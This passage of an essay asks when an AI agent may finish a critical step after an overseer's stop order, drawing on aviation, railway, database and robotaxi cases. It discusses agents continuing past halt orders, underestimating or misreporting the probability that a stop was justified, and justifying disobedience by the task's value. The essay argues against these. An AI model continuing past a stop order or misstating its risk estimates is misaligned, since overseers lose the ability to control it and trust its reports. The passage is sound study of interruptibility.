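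V1 is the speed above which the aircraft can no longer stop in the available distance, and it assumes that the runway ahead is clear. That assumption is a weakness because, if the controller has seen another aircraft crossing, braking and hitting it at 60 knots may be better than hitting it at 150. The pilot knows the danger of stopping but may not know why the controller wants a stop, and has no time to ask.

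### Ameristar 9363

A crew can also override the commitment to take off. The FAA tells pilots to continue after V1 unless they have reason to conclude that the aircraft is "unsafe or unable to fly". On 8 March 2017, a captain at Willow Run Airport in Michigan reached that conclusion when the aircraft was well above its V1 of 139 knots.

The flight was Ameristar 9363, a charter carrying 110 passengers, including the University of Michigan basketball team. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explains what went wrong. The aircraft had stood for two days near a large hangar in strong winds. Turbulence from the hangar slammed the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that raise the nose, up and down until one jammed. The crew's checks could not reveal the jam because the control column on this type of aircraft moves only small tabs on the elevators,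 and the tabs still worked.

The crew had sensibly agreed to raise the nose a little later than usual because of the gusts. The call to raise it came about five seconds after V1. The captain pulled back on the column and nothing happened, so he pulled harder. Twelve seconds after V1, he rejected the takeoff.

"Don't abort above V1 like that," said the other pilot, who was training him on this version of the aircraft.

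"It wasn't flying," the captain replied.

The aircraft left the pavement at about 100 knots, crossed 950 feet of grass, hit a fence and came to rest across a road. Everyone got out, and one passenger had a minor injury. The NTSB called the captain's decision "both quick and appropriate". To stop on the runway, he would have had to brake four seconds earlier, when he had been pulling on the column for only three seconds. On its previous takeoff, the aircraft had only just begun to respond after three seconds, so he could not yet have known that anything was wrong.

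The rule to continue a takeoff after V1 assumes that the aircraft can fly. This one could not, so the captain could only affect how fast it was going when it reached the end of the runway. The airline's manual allowed a high-speed rejection when there was serious doubt that the aircraft could fly, so stopping did not break the rule. But the airline had never trained its MD-80 crews to reject a takeoff after V1.

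The other pilot's conduct matters as much. He was the instructor and formally in command of the flight, and he thought the captain was making a mistake. He began to reach for the controls, saw that the captain had already cut the thrust, and helped him brake instead. The airline's procedures left the decision to reject a takeoff to the captain alone. The NTSB thought it could have been catastrophic if the instructor had taken over and tried to continue the takeoff, because the aircraft couldn't fly.

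It is hard to write an exception that lets the Michigan captain stop but that others won't misuse. Van Es describes a crew at Frankfurt who heard a loud bang late in the takeoff and then felt severe vibration. The captain had never known an aircraft to shake like that, concluded that it was unsafe to fly and rejected the takeoff. A tyre had burst, and pieces of it had gone through an engine's casing and hit the wing without damaging it. The crew stopped the aircraft on the runway. Both captains believed the exception applied, but the Michigan captain had tested his belief by pulling on the column.

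The grass at Willow Run was there because of a long campaign. In 1977 the NTSB asked the FAA to require a clear area of up to 1,000 feet beyond the runways at certified airports, and the FAA replied that this was impractical for existing ones. The FAA reversed its position in 1999, and Willow Run got its full safety area between 2006 and 2009. The grass made a late stop much less dangerous, as the techniques for leaving an abdomen open did in surgery. It would be worth having even if no captain were ever right to stop after V1, because some will do it anyway.

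### Pilots who should abandon a landing

During landing, pilots tend to make the opposite mistake. Airlines set limits on how fast an aircraft may be flying and descending, among other things, when it reaches a certain height above the runway. An approach outside those limits is unstable, and the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, estimated that about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and found that crews go around in only about 3 per cent of those. So out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and in about 388 of those the crew lands anyway, against the airline's policy.

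An earlier task force studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing. In 42 per cent of them, it found "press-on-itis", pilots' term for continuing an approach when conditions suggest they shouldn't.

To find out why this happens, Blajev and Curtis drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots and a smaller one of airline managers. The pilots did not think the limits were realistic. The managers were mostly disengaged, and only 164 of the 880 visits to their survey page led to a completed survey. Experience probably makes this worse, because nearly all unstable approaches must end in an ordinary landing, since accidents are far rarer than 4 per cent, and each such landing gives the crew another reason to think the limit is too strict.

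The pilots have a point, because crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis concede that the existing guidance may require go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. They still estimate that going around could prevent about half of all airline accidents, although they describe the studies behind this estimate as somewhat subjective. Enforcing the limits would not prevent all of these accidents, because just over half of the landings that ended off the runway followed a fully stable approach.

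Pilots seem to react to how the danger feels. A simple bias towards finishing what they had started would not explain why they wrongly reject so many takeoffs. A bang at 150 knots is frightening, and braking feels like the cautious response. An approach that is slightly too fast gets that way gradually, with the runway in view and the work nearly done. In both situations, the pilot has to do something that feels wrong in order to follow the rule.

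### Does a speed fixed in advance beat judgement?

V1 is justified partly because a pilot travelling at 140 knots cannot judge by eye how far the aircraft will take to stop at its current weight and in that day's temperature. For this reason, the FAA tells pilots to respect V1 however much runway appears to remain. Most overruns after a rejected takeoff happened on runways longer than the aircraft needed, which suggests that pilots use spare runway badly.

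Deciding in advance also prevents dithering. Business & Commercial Aviation's *Rethinking V1* (2021) recounts a crash that began when several tyres failed during takeoff. The captain reduced thrust for about a second, increased it for another, and then committed to stopping. Either stopping or continuing would probably have gone better if he had not switched between them.

The accident data partly support this. From 1994 on, 44 per cent of the late rejections that ended badly were wrong decisions and 32 per cent were right ones. The pilots were therefore right in about two-fifths of the cases that van Es could classify, which is a lot of exceptions for a rule that is supposed to have very few. The data give good reason to think that stopping late is dangerous and that pilots often misjudge when it is necessary. They cannot show how much worse pilots would do on judgement alone, because no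 airline flies without V1 and so there is no comparison group.

Van Es suspects that V1 works best for engine failures, where the pilot only has to establish whether the engine has failed and whether the aircraft has passed V1. For a strange vibration or a burst tyre, the pilot has to decide what "unsafe to fly" means, with little guidance and almost no time. His data seem to fit this, since 82 per cent of the late rejections from 1994 on had nothing to do with an engine. But engine failures and engine warnings were still the most common reason for the wrong decisions, at 31 per cent, so a clear rule does not guarantee that people will follow it in a crisis.

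The landing figures are stronger evidence of the same point, since those limits are also fixed in advance and crews ignore them about 97 per cent of the time. V1 has some advantages over them. It is calculated for that aircraft on that runway, and a colleague calls it out at the moment it applies. After V1, the crew also carries on with what it is already doing, whereas a go-around means abandoning a landing that will probably be fine. Blajev and Curtis think automatic cockpit alerts could be the most effective way to get crews to go around, because the alerts leave less to the pilot's assessment.

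In the records case, the company could set a commitment point in the same way, even if it had the agent declare its critical steps in advance. The agent would halt immediately if told to before it starts moving a block, but would finish the block first if it had already pointed the billing software at the new copies. The company would also need a version of the Ameristar exception for when the new database stops accepting records and the agent cannot finish the block. A separate program should check for this, because an agent left to judge whether it can still finish may keep trying for a long time.

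## Database transactions interrupted halfway

A database, unlike an aircraft past V1, can often return to the state it was in before an operation began by undoing the part already finished. This is called rollback. Where rollback is reliable, an agent can halt in the middle of a critical step without leaving anything half done, so it doesn't need permission to finish.

The standard example is a bank transfer. Suppose Ana has £500, Ben has £200, and the bank's computer is moving £100 from her account to his. It takes the money out of Ana's account, but the power fails before it adds it to Ben's. Ana now has £400, Ben still has £200, and £100 has vanished.

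Database designers prevent this by treating the two changes as one transaction. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where a deal binds either everyone who signs it or nobody. A transaction either commits, and all of its changes last, or aborts, and none do. This property is called atomicity.

### How a log repairs a half-finished transfer

A computer can't change two accounts at exactly the same instant. It can, however, write down each change before making it, in a separate record on disk called a write-ahead log. The transfer then goes like this:

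1. The system writes in the log that transfer 17 will change Ana's balance from £500 to £400.
2. It changes Ana's balance.
3. It writes in the log that transfer 17 will change Ben's balance from £200 to £300.
4. It changes Ben's balance.
5. It writes a commit record in the log, which marks transfer 17 as complete.

If the power fails after step 2, the system reads the log when it restarts, finds no commit record for transfer 17, and sets Ana's balance back to £500. If it has several changes to undo, it starts with the latest, as Temple University's *Transactions II* explains. If the power fails after step 5, the transfer stands. Many systems hold recent changes in memory to save time, so some of the new balances may not have reached the disk. The system fills those in from the log.

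The system has to write the log entry before it changes the data. If it changed Ana's balance and crashed before recording the old one, it would have nothing to restore. The power may also fail during the repair, so designers make every repair safe to repeat. For example, a repair sets the balance to £500 instead of adding £100, because adding £100 twice would give the wrong balance. Real systems also keep copies of the log on several devices in case one fails.

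The transfer commits when the commit record reaches the log, according to *Two-phase commit*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington. This commitment point is more forgiving than V1 because stopping is safe on either side of it. The transfer is undone if the halt comes just before the record reaches the log, and completed if it comes just after.

An immediate stop therefore does no lasting damage to the data, and the repair doesn't depend on the stopped program. Gray points out that cancellation needs no separate mechanism, because the one that cleans up after a crash can also undo a transaction that a person has decided to abandon.

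If the company in the records case kept its old records, new records and billing settings in one database, it could make each block a transaction. A stop order halfway through a block would then leave the whole block in its old place. An agent that declared the entire migration a single transaction would gain no running time, because the halt would still take effect at once. But the halt would undo a night's work, which might make the manager reluctant to order it, so short transactions are better.

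The database also has to hide unfinished changes from everyone else. If Ben could spend his new £100 before the transfer committed, undoing the transfer would mean undoing his purchase too. Databases usually do this with a lock, which makes other transactions wait until this one commits or aborts.

### Why Java removed its command for killing a thread

Programs keep no log of most of what they do in memory, so an abrupt halt there can do real damage. For example, a program in the Java programming language can run several threads, which are separate streams of work that share the same memory. For many years, a command called Thread.stop let one thread kill another immediately.

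Threads use locks for the same reason that databases do. A thread that is moving money between two balances in memory locks both so that no other thread reads them halfway through. *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, explains that when Thread.stop killed such a thread, it released the thread's locks but didn't repair the data. Other threads could then read the wrong balances and keep working with them. The program gave no warning, so the errors might appear much later and elsewhere in the program.

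Keeping the locks would have left every other thread that needed those balances waiting forever. Ending the whole program would at least have discarded the damaged memory.

Java's developers began discouraging the `Thread.stop` command in 1998, according to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, and disabled it in version 20, according to OpenJDK's *Remove Thread.stop*. *Why Java's Thread.stop() Was Finally Removed in JDK 26*, by Java Tech Enthusiast, reports that they removed it from version 26, which came out in March 2026. Programmers now use cooperative interruption instead. One thread sends another a request to stop, and the second checks for requests at points where it can halt safely. This is a controlled stop, so it depends on the second thread's cooperation, and a badly written thread may never check.

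### Two banks that must agree

One log is not enough if Ana and Ben use different banks. Each bank can make its own half of the transfer atomic, but one bank might commit while the other aborts. Two-phase commit prevents this by adding a coordinator, a program that collects a vote from each bank.

In the first phase, the coordinator asks both banks whether they are ready to commit. Before voting yes, a bank saves to disk whatever it will need to either commit or abort. In the second phase, the coordinator tells both banks to commit if both voted yes, or to abort if either voted no or took too long to answer.

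Jim Gray described two-phase commit in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978). Lomet (2000), reviewing that work, recalls that it was the first to cover commit protocols and crash recovery together. In 1981 Gray compared the protocol to a wedding, in which the minister asks each person in turn and then pronounces them married. A bank may back out for any reason until it votes. By voting yes, it "abdicates the right to unilaterally abort". It can't commit alone either, because the other bank may have voted no.

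Gray says the protocol is meant to keep this period as short as possible, but it can still become very long. Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, imagines three computers, one of them the coordinator. The third computer votes yes, and then the other two crash before it receives the result. The second may have aborted, or all three may have voted yes and the second may have carried out an order to commit just before crashing. The third computer cannot tell which happened, and if it guesses wrong, the databases will disagree. So it waits, with its data locked, until somebody repairs one of the others.

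If a stop order reaches a participant after it has voted to commit but before it learns the outcome, finishing and undoing the transaction may both be wrong. The participant can halt safely, since its vote is on disk and it can go back to waiting when it restarts. But its locks have to stay in place, and they may block other people's work. An exception that lets the participant finish before halting would not help, because it cannot finish by itself.

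If the coordinator were an AI agent, an overseer who stopped it between the vote and the announcement could leave every participant in this position. An ordinary program that keeps running after the agent halts would be a better coordinator.

Skeen also proved when a protocol avoids this kind of waiting. For each state that a participant can be in, one lists the states that the others might be in at the same moment. The protocol never makes a working participant wait for a crashed one if and only if two conditions hold:

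- No participant is ever in a state where, for all it can tell, another may have committed or may have aborted.
- No participant can have committed while another still does not know that everyone voted yes.

A participant that has voted yes in two-phase commit violates both conditions. Skeen adds a round in which the participants learn that the vote was unanimous before any of them commits. The participants that survive a crash can then agree on an outcome among themselves.

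The proof assumes that the network never fails and always reports crashes correctly, an assumption real networks don't meet. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, complained that they knew of no earlier protocol of this kind with a complete algorithm and a proof of correctness. Their own version, Paxos Commit, uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and can make progress as long as *F* + 1 of them are working. With three coordinators, one can fail without making participants wait, but they still have to wait if two fail. The protocol also requires more messages.

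### Booking a trip, with a stop before and after the ticket

Locks are tolerable when a transaction lasts a second or two, but booking a trip may take days, and no airline would lock its seats for that long. Another problem is deadlock, in which transactions wait for each other's locks and none can proceed. Gray reports that deadlocks increase with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size produces sixteen times as many.

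*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long job, called a saga, into short transactions that each commit separately. Each step has a compensating transaction that makes up for it if the job isn't completed. If a saga stops after its third step, the system runs the compensations for steps three, two and one, in that order. The saga isn't atomic, because other people can see and use the result of each step before the job is over.

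Some steps have no acceptable compensation. A saga's pivot is the step after which it can no longer go back. The system must be able to compensate for every step before the pivot and retry every step after the pivot until that step succeeds.

Suppose an AI agent is booking a work trip in four steps:

| Step | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| 1. Hold a seat on a flight | Release the seat, free of charge |
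| 2. Reserve a hotel room | Cancel, for a £30 fee |
| 3. Buy the non-refundable plane ticket for £220 (the pivot) | No way to undo it |
| 4. Email the ticket and hotel details to the traveller | No way to undo it, but safe to resend |

If the stop order comes after step 2, the system cancels the room, releases the seat and halts. The company has lost £30 and has no trip. If the order comes after step 3, undoing the bookings would cost £250 and leave the company with no trip. The system therefore runs the saga forward by sending the email, so that the traveller can use the ticket, and then halts without booking restaurants.

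Finishing the remaining steps only makes sense if someone still wants the trip. If the manager stopped the agent because it had the wrong week, emailing the ticket achieves nothing, and it is best to cancel the room and accept the loss. The pivot marks the point where undoing stops being possible, but it doesn't show whether the finished job is worth having.

Compensation also means that work continues after the stop order, since something has to cancel the hotel, but the agent doesn't have to do it. Gray suggested in 1981 that each step should record its compensation in a log, where a separate program can find it. If all else failed, the compensation could be a message to a person: "Help, I can't handle this".

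The designer can often move the pivot later so that fewer stop orders arrive too late. For example, the agent can find the hotel, get the manager's approval and check the dates before it buys the ticket. Some designs put the pivot early instead. In Lynx, a database system described in a University of Waterloo reading list, users can cancel only during the first step, and the system reports success as soon as that step is done.

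### Compensation is not reversal

Rollback restores the old values without anyone outside the transaction seeing the new ones. Compensation happens after other people have seen the change and perhaps acted on it. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, promise only that compensation leaves the database in a consistent state, which may differ from the state it would have reached if the original transaction had never happened.

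Suppose a bank mistakenly takes £100 from Ana's £500 balance, leaving £400, and her £1,000 salary then arrives. Restoring the old balance of £500 would erase her salary. The bank has to add £100 to the current balance instead, which brings it to the correct £1,500. But if a £450 rent payment bounced before the salary arrived, the added £100 doesn't cover the landlord's late fee.

Gray called actions that nobody can undo "real", and his examples involved cash dispensers and airplane wings. A bank can correct Ana's balance after a cash machine pays out too much, but it can't take back the notes. A settled payment is similar because the money now belongs to someone else. The payer can ask the recipient to send a separate payment back, but the recipient may refuse or be unable to pay.

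Other actions are only partly reversible. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that a language model operates, proposes that online services offer an "undo" for each request and state its limits. Some requests would be reversible only for a certain time, and others, such as renting a server, might be reversible except for the bill.

Researchers disagree even about how to classify a sent email. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for AI agents, uses a travel booking much like the one above and classes the confirmation email as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course while working, classes a sent email as something a correction can compensate for. Either classification can be reasonable, depending on the email. A correction is usually enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but it does little for a patient whose medical records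 went to a stranger.

Gray's solution for real actions, such as dispensing cash, was to delay them. The system records them in the log and carries them out only after the transaction commits, so if it is interrupted before then, no cash is dispensed. Each action has a number so that the receiving device can ignore duplicates.

### Giving AI agents an undo

Since 2025, researchers have been adapting these methods to AI agents' tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software. This is difficult because the tools usually belong to different companies and don't share a log.

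Several systems compensate after something goes wrong. *SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each step, so that the system can compensate for the step even if the agent that took it is no longer available. Like other sagas, it gives up strict atomicity. In its evaluations, described in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024), language models without such support often lost track of a plan's overall constraints, particularly when something unexpected forced a change. This is a reason not to leave an agent to improvise its own clean-up. STRATUS, described in *POLAR* (2026), gives the job to a separate undo agent, which records the actions taken and can reverse them.

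*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) puts a program between the agent and its tools. The program logs each call as pending before making it, and if an error occurs, it looks up the compensation for each earlier call. If it finds none, it assumes the call had no side effects. This assumption is dangerous, since a tool for sending email may have no compensation because a sent email can't be undone.

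Undoing only part of the work can also do damage if later steps depend on it. *DART* (2026) checks for such dependencies before it allows a rollback. It recovered correctly in cases where simpler methods failed, and an audit across five kinds of task found that it allowed no unsafe rollbacks. Its results also suggest that regularly saving copies of the agent's state, which many systems already do, isn't enough to make a partial rollback safe.

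All of these systems must determine what has already happened, and sometimes they can't. If an agent sends a payment request and the connection drops, the payment may or may not have gone through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that an error message does not prove that nothing happened. An immediate stop can create the same uncertainty if it comes between a request and its reply.

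Ordinary software often handles an interrupted transaction by running the job again, but an AI agent may do something different the second time. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends recording every model output and tool reply, so that the system can repeat the job from the record without calling the model again. Each request also carries a unique number, so a shop that receives the same order twice fills it only once. This works only if the shop checks the numbers, and the agent's owner cannot add that check from outside. If the outcome is still unknown, *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks any automatic repeat until there is enough evidence of what happened.

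Gray's approach of holding back anything irreversible is more promising for stop orders. *Cordon* (2026) lets an agent change its own working files freely, but holds its effects on the outside world until the whole task is ready to commit. The system then checks the results and the agent's authority, and either releases the effects or discards them. If an overseer stops the agent before that point, no emails have gone out. But many tasks need a response from the outside world along the way. An agent can't negotiate with a supplier if its first message is held until the negotiation is over. Such a task needs several commits, and each one releases effects that a later stop can't undo.

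Someone also has to decide which actions to hold back. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They applied a guard based on these classes to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In 29 of the runs, they could identify an action that an attack had caused, and the guard would have asked for approval before every one. A simpler guard that only distinguished reading from writing would have caught 18. The new guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, so it would hardly have slowed the agents down. But 29 attacks is a small sample, and attackers in recorded runs cannot adapt to a guard.

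The classes are less certain than these results suggest. Of the 481 tools whose makers' labels could be compared with Waghmare and Sufi's classes, 118 had labels that disagreed. A reviewer working with AI help approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched Waghmare and Sufi's. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, the two researchers' ability to recover the earlier state depended on whether anyone had saved it and on what had changed since.

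Most agents have much less protection than this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability it looked for. If an intruder plants a false record and an agent takes an irreversible action because of it, the vast majority of the systems surveyed cannot trace which other decisions relied on that record, so they cannot return to a state that their owners can trust.

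## When finishing a step before halting is justified

Most agents cannot reliably undo their work, so the company in the records case still has to decide when one may finish a block after a stop order. The rules for surgeons, pilots and databases point to broadly the same answer. Finishing a critical step before halting is justified only if:

1. Halting now would be worse than finishing.
2. Nobody can safely undo the part already done.
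3. The rest of the step is short and has a fixed end.
4. The step ends in a safe state.
5. Carrying on does not cause the harm that the overseer gave the order to prevent.

### What each condition rules out

Many jobs can be interrupted without serious harm. An agent that halts halfway through writing a report leaves it unfinished. If an agent moving customer records to another database halts between two blocks of records, the customers are split across two databases, which is a nuisance, but every bill is correct.

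The condition about undoing deserves its own line because a person absorbed in a job tends to compare finishing it with abandoning it and forget that there may be something in between. Surgeons, for example, had to invent ways of leaving an operation safely unfinished. The condition does overlap with the first, since halting is rarely worse than finishing if someone can put everything back. Undoing also takes time. If restoring the old records takes two minutes and finishing the block takes forty seconds, an agent that does its own undoing will run longer than one that finishes.

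A short step limits the damage if the decision to finish was wrong, and a fixed end lets others see when the agent has overrun. How short the step must be depends on how fast the harm builds. Ten minutes may be acceptable for a train leaving a tunnel but is far too long for an agent emailing medical records to a stranger.

If a step doesn't end in a safe state, the agent will have another reason to continue when it finishes the step, and the exception can extend to the whole job. Takeoff is a partial example, because it ends in the air, where no aircraft can halt. The company should therefore check that the billing software works with half the customers moved before it treats the end of a block as a safe place to halt.

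The last condition causes the most trouble in all three fields. A surgeon who closes a wound against the patient's will is doing a little of what the patient wanted to prevent. A pilot past V1, or a booking system that has already bought the ticket, may not be told the reason for the order to stop, and an agent may likewise receive only the word "stop". The manager may have run out of budget or discovered that the new database belongs to a thief.

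### A simple model of the choice

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *L* be the loss that finishing the step would avoid. Let *q* be the chance that the overseer gave the order because continuing is harmful, and let *H* be the size of that harm. The agent should finish only if

*L* > *q* × *H*

Suppose that halting mid-block would cost the company £100 in wrong bills, and that finishing a harmful block would cost £10,000.

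- If *q* is 0.5%, finishing has an expected cost of £50 and avoids a loss of £100, so the agent should finish.
- If *q* is 5%, finishing has an expected cost of £500, so the agent should halt.

The two options are equally good when *q* is *L* ÷ *H*, which is 1% here. This threshold is lower if the agent might fail to finish. An agent that completes the block only half the time avoids a loss of £50 on average, so it should halt whenever *q* is above 0.5%.

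The decision then depends on *q*, and a mistaken agent will tend to set it too low. Suppose that 50 of the company's last 1,000 stop orders came from managers who had seen that continuing was harmful. That makes *q* 5%, so the agent should halt. But suppose the agent first checks its work with a test that catches nine out of ten harmful blocks and never flags a harmless one. The test will catch 45 of the 50 harmful blocks and pass the other five, along with the 950 harmless ones. An agent that finds nothing wrong will therefore put *q* at 5 ÷ 955, or about 0.5%, and finish.

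That calculation is correct only if the check can catch the agent's mistake. An agent that has misread which database to use will look at the address again, see that it matches what it believes, and pass the block. If all 50 harmful blocks involve mistakes of this kind, the check catches none of them, and *q* is still 5%. The agent believes finishing has an expected cost of about £50 when it is £500. Thinking longer won't help, because the agent starts from the same misreading each time.

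An agent can also go wrong by failing to treat the halt order as evidence that a block is harmful. Managers do not stop blocks at random, so *q* should be the share of harmful blocks among those they stop. An agent that ignores the order might instead use the share among all blocks, such as one in 10,000.

For these reasons, the company should set *q* itself, using its records of why managers stopped its agents. An agent might also have a motive to report a lower figure than it believes. Even the company will struggle to show that *q* is low enough. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 1%, it would need about 300 stop orders in a row with no harmful case, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Few companies will have such a record for a new agent, and a single intruder could make it worthless.

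Reducing *H* is easier. If a finished block can do at most £1,000 of damage, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, so finishing can be justified even when the company is much less certain why the manager said stop. Permission to finish therefore best suits steps that would do little harm even if the agent had misunderstood the whole task.

The model does not include the option of pausing briefly while someone else looks at the situation. Pausing would often be the best choice, though its downside depends on how soon that person answers.

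### Reasons that do not count

*L* covers only the damage from leaving the step half done, not the value of the task. If it included that value, the most important tasks would be the hardest to stop, and an agent that thought it was curing a disease could justify ignoring almost any order. The benefits of finishing the migration belong to the company, and the manager is entitled to give them up.

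Effort already spent doesn't justify finishing a step either. Suppose an agent has moved 900 of the 1,000 records in a block, leaving them in a state that produces wrong bills. Those wrong bills are the only reason to move the rest. If the billing software could handle the 900 records as they are, the agent would have no reason to continue, however long they had taken to move. Having to redo the work later is a real drawback, but nearly every interruption has it, so counting it would make almost every step critical.

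The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions should be fairly stable. Somebody who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train does not reconsider at every street corner, because deliberating takes time and other people may have made plans that rely on the decision. One might infer that an agent that has decided to move a block has some reason to finish moving it.

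This account gives little support to a completion exception, though it sensibly explains why people shouldn't keep changing their minds. Stability is a reason not to reconsider a plan without good cause, and a stop order is a very good cause. The need for stability also applies to the whole plan from the moment someone adopts it, so it gives no special reason to continue during the forty seconds when halting is dangerous.

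One way to separate these reasons is to imagine that a different agent takes over halfway through the block. The new agent has no effort to protect and no earlier intention to honour, because those depend on who has been doing the work. It still has a reason to finish, because customers would get wrong bills if it halted. The new agent could also see the value of the task, so that value has to be excluded for a different reason, which is that the manager may give it up.

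### A train on fire in a tunnel

Japan's national railway once told its staff not to stop trains unless they had to. In May 1962, a passenger train hit a derailed freight train at Mikawashima in Tokyo. The collision injured only 25 people, but passengers climbed out and walked along the next track. Almost six minutes later, another train ran into them and the wreckage. In all, 160 people died. According to *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima* in the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures, the railway then reversed its policy and began stopping trains as soon as any accident happened, whatever its scale.

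The manual applied this to fires in tunnels of any length. *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) compares two fires in the nearly 14-kilometre Hokuriku Tunnel.

In December 1969 a generator car caught fire on a sleeper train carrying about 500 people through a tunnel. The driver thought that stopping inside the tunnel would make it harder to evacuate passengers and fight the fire, so he or she kept going for about five minutes and stopped 300 metres beyond the exit. Meanwhile, the crew moved passengers away from the burning car and the control room held other trains. Firefighters put the fire out and nobody was hurt. The railway punished the driver for breaking the rule by not stopping in the tunnel.

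In November 1972 a dining car caught fire on another night train in the same tunnel, with about 760 people on board. This driver followed the manual and stopped about five kilometres in. The crew could not put out the fire, so they spent half an hour trying to uncouple the burning car. They separated the cars behind it but not those in front. They then decided to drive out of the tunnel, but the power failed 39 minutes after the train had stopped. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning and 714 were injured.

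Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that the train could have left the tunnel in five to ten minutes, well before the power failed. Continuing would have met all five conditions. The tunnel relied on passing trains for ventilation, according to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*, so halting there was much more dangerous than halting outside. The rest of the step was short and ended in the open air. Continuing would not have caused another accident like Mikawashima, because the control room could hold other trains while this one drove out, as it had in 1969.

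Two fires are a small sample, and the 1969 train may have been lucky as well as sensibly driven. But the second fire shows a weakness in the advice to stop first and think afterwards, which assumes that it will be possible to start again. By the time the 1972 crew changed their minds, the train could not move.

The railway later told drivers to leave the tunnel first if the train could still run, and it withdrew the punishment of the 1969 driver. Hisamune and Nakayama list that punishment among the reasons the 1972 crew kept to the manual. They also note that after the first fire, the fire service asked for a review of evacuation in the tunnel, and that the railway made no adequate changes.

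The Failure Knowledge Database concludes that staff must not follow a manual blindly in an emergency. That seems fair for a driver who can smell the smoke and whose own life is at risk, but it is riskier advice for an AI agent that may have misread the situation. The new rule required much less judgement, because a driver needed to know only whether the train was in a tunnel and could still run. The railway could have written this rule in 1969, when someone had just shown that it worked.

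### Passenger alarms and grounded airliners

European trains now make a similar distinction when a passenger pulls the alarm. CEN's *Railway applications* (2014, amended in 2022) is the mainline part of EN 16334, the standard for how the alarm should work. According to BSI, the British standards body, the alarm tells the driver that there is an emergency, and the driver may then keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform or if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm.

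At a platform, where halting is already safe, the driver cannot choose to keep going. Elsewhere, the train stops unless a person responds, so it will not continue to the next station if the driver has collapsed. A company could copy this by having its agent halt unless someone other than the agent confirms that it should finish. The comparison is imperfect because a passenger does not oversee the driver. The passenger's alarm is closer to a warning than an order, and the driver may know things about the line that the passenger does not.

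The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case because flying the aircraft at all was dangerous. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Three days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the type. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) allowed aircraft already in flight to complete their "soonest planned landing" but not to take off again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a flight-tracking map showed about three dozen in the air at the time.

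Those aircraft could not stop in midair, so the alternative was to send them to the nearest suitable airport. The FAA should have done that under the strictest reading of the fifth condition, since every extra minute in the air carried the risk that the order was meant to end. In the model, *q* was close to 1, because the FAA had certainly given the order for fear that continuing was dangerous.

The exception can still be defended, because *H* is the harm expected from the rest of this flight, not from another year of flying the type. The two aircraft had crashed 13 minutes and six minutes after takeoff, and the evidence that prompted the order concerned how the aircraft behaved just after takeoff. Many of the aircraft in the air had presumably passed the most dangerous part of the flight. Diverting dozens of crews to airports they hadn't planned for would also have carried some risk. The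 FAA did not give this reasoning in its order, and the argument is weakest for an aircraft that had just taken off and had several hours left to fly.

The FAA also kept the exception narrow. An aircraft due to make two stops had to end its journey at the first. To then fly it elsewhere for storage or repair without passengers, the airline could apply for a separate permit. The FAA made the exception itself and knew why it had given the order, so no pilot had to guess at *q*. A manager who stops an agent could likewise say whether it may finish the block.

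### The Cruise car that pulled over

Driverless cars are the closest comparison to AI agents, because software decides whether they continue. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieces together what happened next from two investigation reports.

The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

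Nobody had ordered this car to stop, but pulling over was a controlled stop of the kind that engineers usually recommend. The industry calls the goal of such a stop a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

Pulling over would have passed every test for finishing a step before halting if the software's picture of events had been correct. A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, and the manoeuvre was short and ended at the side of the road. But the picture was wrong, and the software also used it to decide, in a fraction of a second, whether it was safe to move. An agent that checks its own work has the same problem.

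Waiting would have done little harm. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. In the investigation report that Cruise (2024) released, one operator recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff after any collision, and says that a car should not move until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone who may be underneath. He also suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged designers to make them move out of the way quickly.

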